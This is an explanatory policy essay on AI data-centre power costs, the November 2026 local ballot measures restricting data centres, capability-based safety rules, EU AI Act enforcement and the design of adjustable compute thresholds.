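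In 2025 Ohio's regulator required large data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, whether they use it or not, for up to 12 years. Requests for power then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Some of the applicants who left may have had real projects and moved them to a state with easier terms, so the 17 gigawatts withdrawn may not all have been speculative. But a planner who had relied on the original requests might have built more than twice as much capacity as was needed.

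Terms like these also determine who pays if the expected demand doesn't arrive. For example, a utility might spend $2 billion on a power plant and lines for one large data centre, and need $200 million a year to recover the cost. If the data centre never opened and the regulator let the utility charge its other customers, a million households would each pay $200 a year. If the developer had to cover 85%, each household would pay $30. But that protection lasts only as long as the contract, and a gas plant can run for 30 years or more, so households could still be paying for it long after a 12-year agreement had expired.

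The Trump administration has relied partly on a "ratepayer protection pledge". Technology companies, state governors and utilities signed the pledge, under which the industry is to cover its own costs, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*. A pledge protects households less than a contract with a minimum payment, especially if the developer runs out of money.

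### The ballot measures of November 2026

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) gives a slightly different count of 44 successful restrictions, 21 of them in Ohio.

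Across the measures, 77% of voters rejected data centre development, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), and more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives. Organisers in Florida heard about utility bills at almost every door. A planner could easily have missed this opposition, because fewer Americans named technology as the country's biggest problem than forecasters in the AI Digest's survey for 2025 had predicted. People who rank other problems higher may still vote against a data centre near their home.

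Mother Jones describes the successful measures as bans or halts to all planned facilities, which overstates what many of them do. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts at least six outright bans. Many other measures apply only above a certain size, typically 25 megawatts, or only for a limited time, such as 180 days. A 25-megawatt cap still allows an ordinary data centre but rules out a one-gigawatt site, which is 40 times as large. A 180-day pause gives a town time to study a proposal and delays a good one only briefly. A Kansas measure goes much further. It imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it.

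So far, local restrictions have hardly affected construction. Tom's Hardware reported that more than 300 local bans across the country had delayed only three projects, with a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts. Developers expect to open 38 gigawatts by 2027, about 16 times as much. One reason is that state law often protects projects that are already approved.

These figures probably understate the eventual effect. Large sites take a long time to build, so most of those due to open in 2027 would already have had permission when people voted. A count of delayed projects also omits any that developers decided not to propose. The November votes are more likely to reduce openings from 2028 onwards, but developers can still move to another town unless a whole state blocks them. A statewide block has become more plausible. FOX 2 Detroit reports that Texas governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has called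 for an immediate moratorium on data centres.

Restrictions also help companies that already have a site. The National Law Review expects existing data centres to face less competition and perhaps charge higher rents. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are looking for small sites of 20 to 30 megawatts, partly because their largest projects face delays. Many of those sites would be below a 25-megawatt cap.

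### Rules that can change with the technology

One proposal is to base developers' duties on what a model can do rather than on how much compute went into it. Under such an "if-then" rule, a developer that finds a specified dangerous ability must add specified safeguards. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and many of these frameworks contain if-then commitments. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models that year because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. It is hard to establish whether the safeguards prevented any harm, and evidence on how well the frameworks work remains limited.

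Capability is a better guide to danger than compute, but it is harder to measure. Suppose a law applied to any model with a time horizon above 24 hours. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so neither Anthropic nor a regulator could have been sure whether the law covered it. A developer can also calculate a model's training compute before paying for it, but can find out what the model can do only after training. A sensible compromise would be to use compute to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide which duties apply.

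Disclosure rules could make companies release evidence sooner, but Europe's experience suggests that the rules need enforcement. Developers of general-purpose models were already required to publish summaries of their training data when the European Commission gained the power to fine them. Less than a month later, on August 29, 2026, its AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary nor taken part in informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). The office also questioned developers of some of the most advanced models about safety and outside testing. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate a model itself.

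That takes people who know how to test models. The European Parliament and Council call for enough permanent, technically expert staff at the AI Office and let it appoint outside experts, but the money for hiring depends on later budgets. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement. METR needed 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data to study a single question, which gives some idea of the work involved.

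Scheduled reviews have a mixed record. The AI Act requires the Commission to keep the list of banned practices under review, and lawmakers added the ban on AI-made sexual images less than two years after the Act entered into force. They might have added it without the review requirement, since the harm was obvious and they were already amending the law. The compute threshold was easier to change, but the Commission had not committed to a new number more than two years after lawmakers chose the old one. A power to update a rule may achieve little without a deadline for deciding.

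Companies object that they can't plan around rules that keep changing. A firm that paid auditors and lawyers to be ready for August 2, 2026, found out in late July that it could have waited, while a competitor that had done nothing saved the money. After that, both may put off preparing for the new deadline of December 2027. The Commission's November 2025 proposal, in a version from the Council of the European Union, would have started the high-risk rules once standards were available. EU lawmakers responded to the companies' objection by setting fixed dates in the final law, so that companies would know when to be ready. But the original dates were fixed too, and they moved because nobody had prepared what companies needed to comply.

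A rule can be adjustable and still fairly predictable if lawmakers publish in advance how it will change. Suppose the EU covered every new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. A developer plans a run of 10^26 operations when the record is 5 × 10^26, so it prepares to comply. By the time it finishes, a rival has trained a model with 2 × 10^27 operations, the threshold has risen to 2 × 10^26, and the developer no longer has to comply. The developer has wasted some money on preparation, but the threshold can only rise, so a developer that had planned to stay below it will never have to comply unexpectedly. The public bears the risk instead, since a model dangerous enough to regulate one year could escape the rules the next just because someone else had built a larger one.
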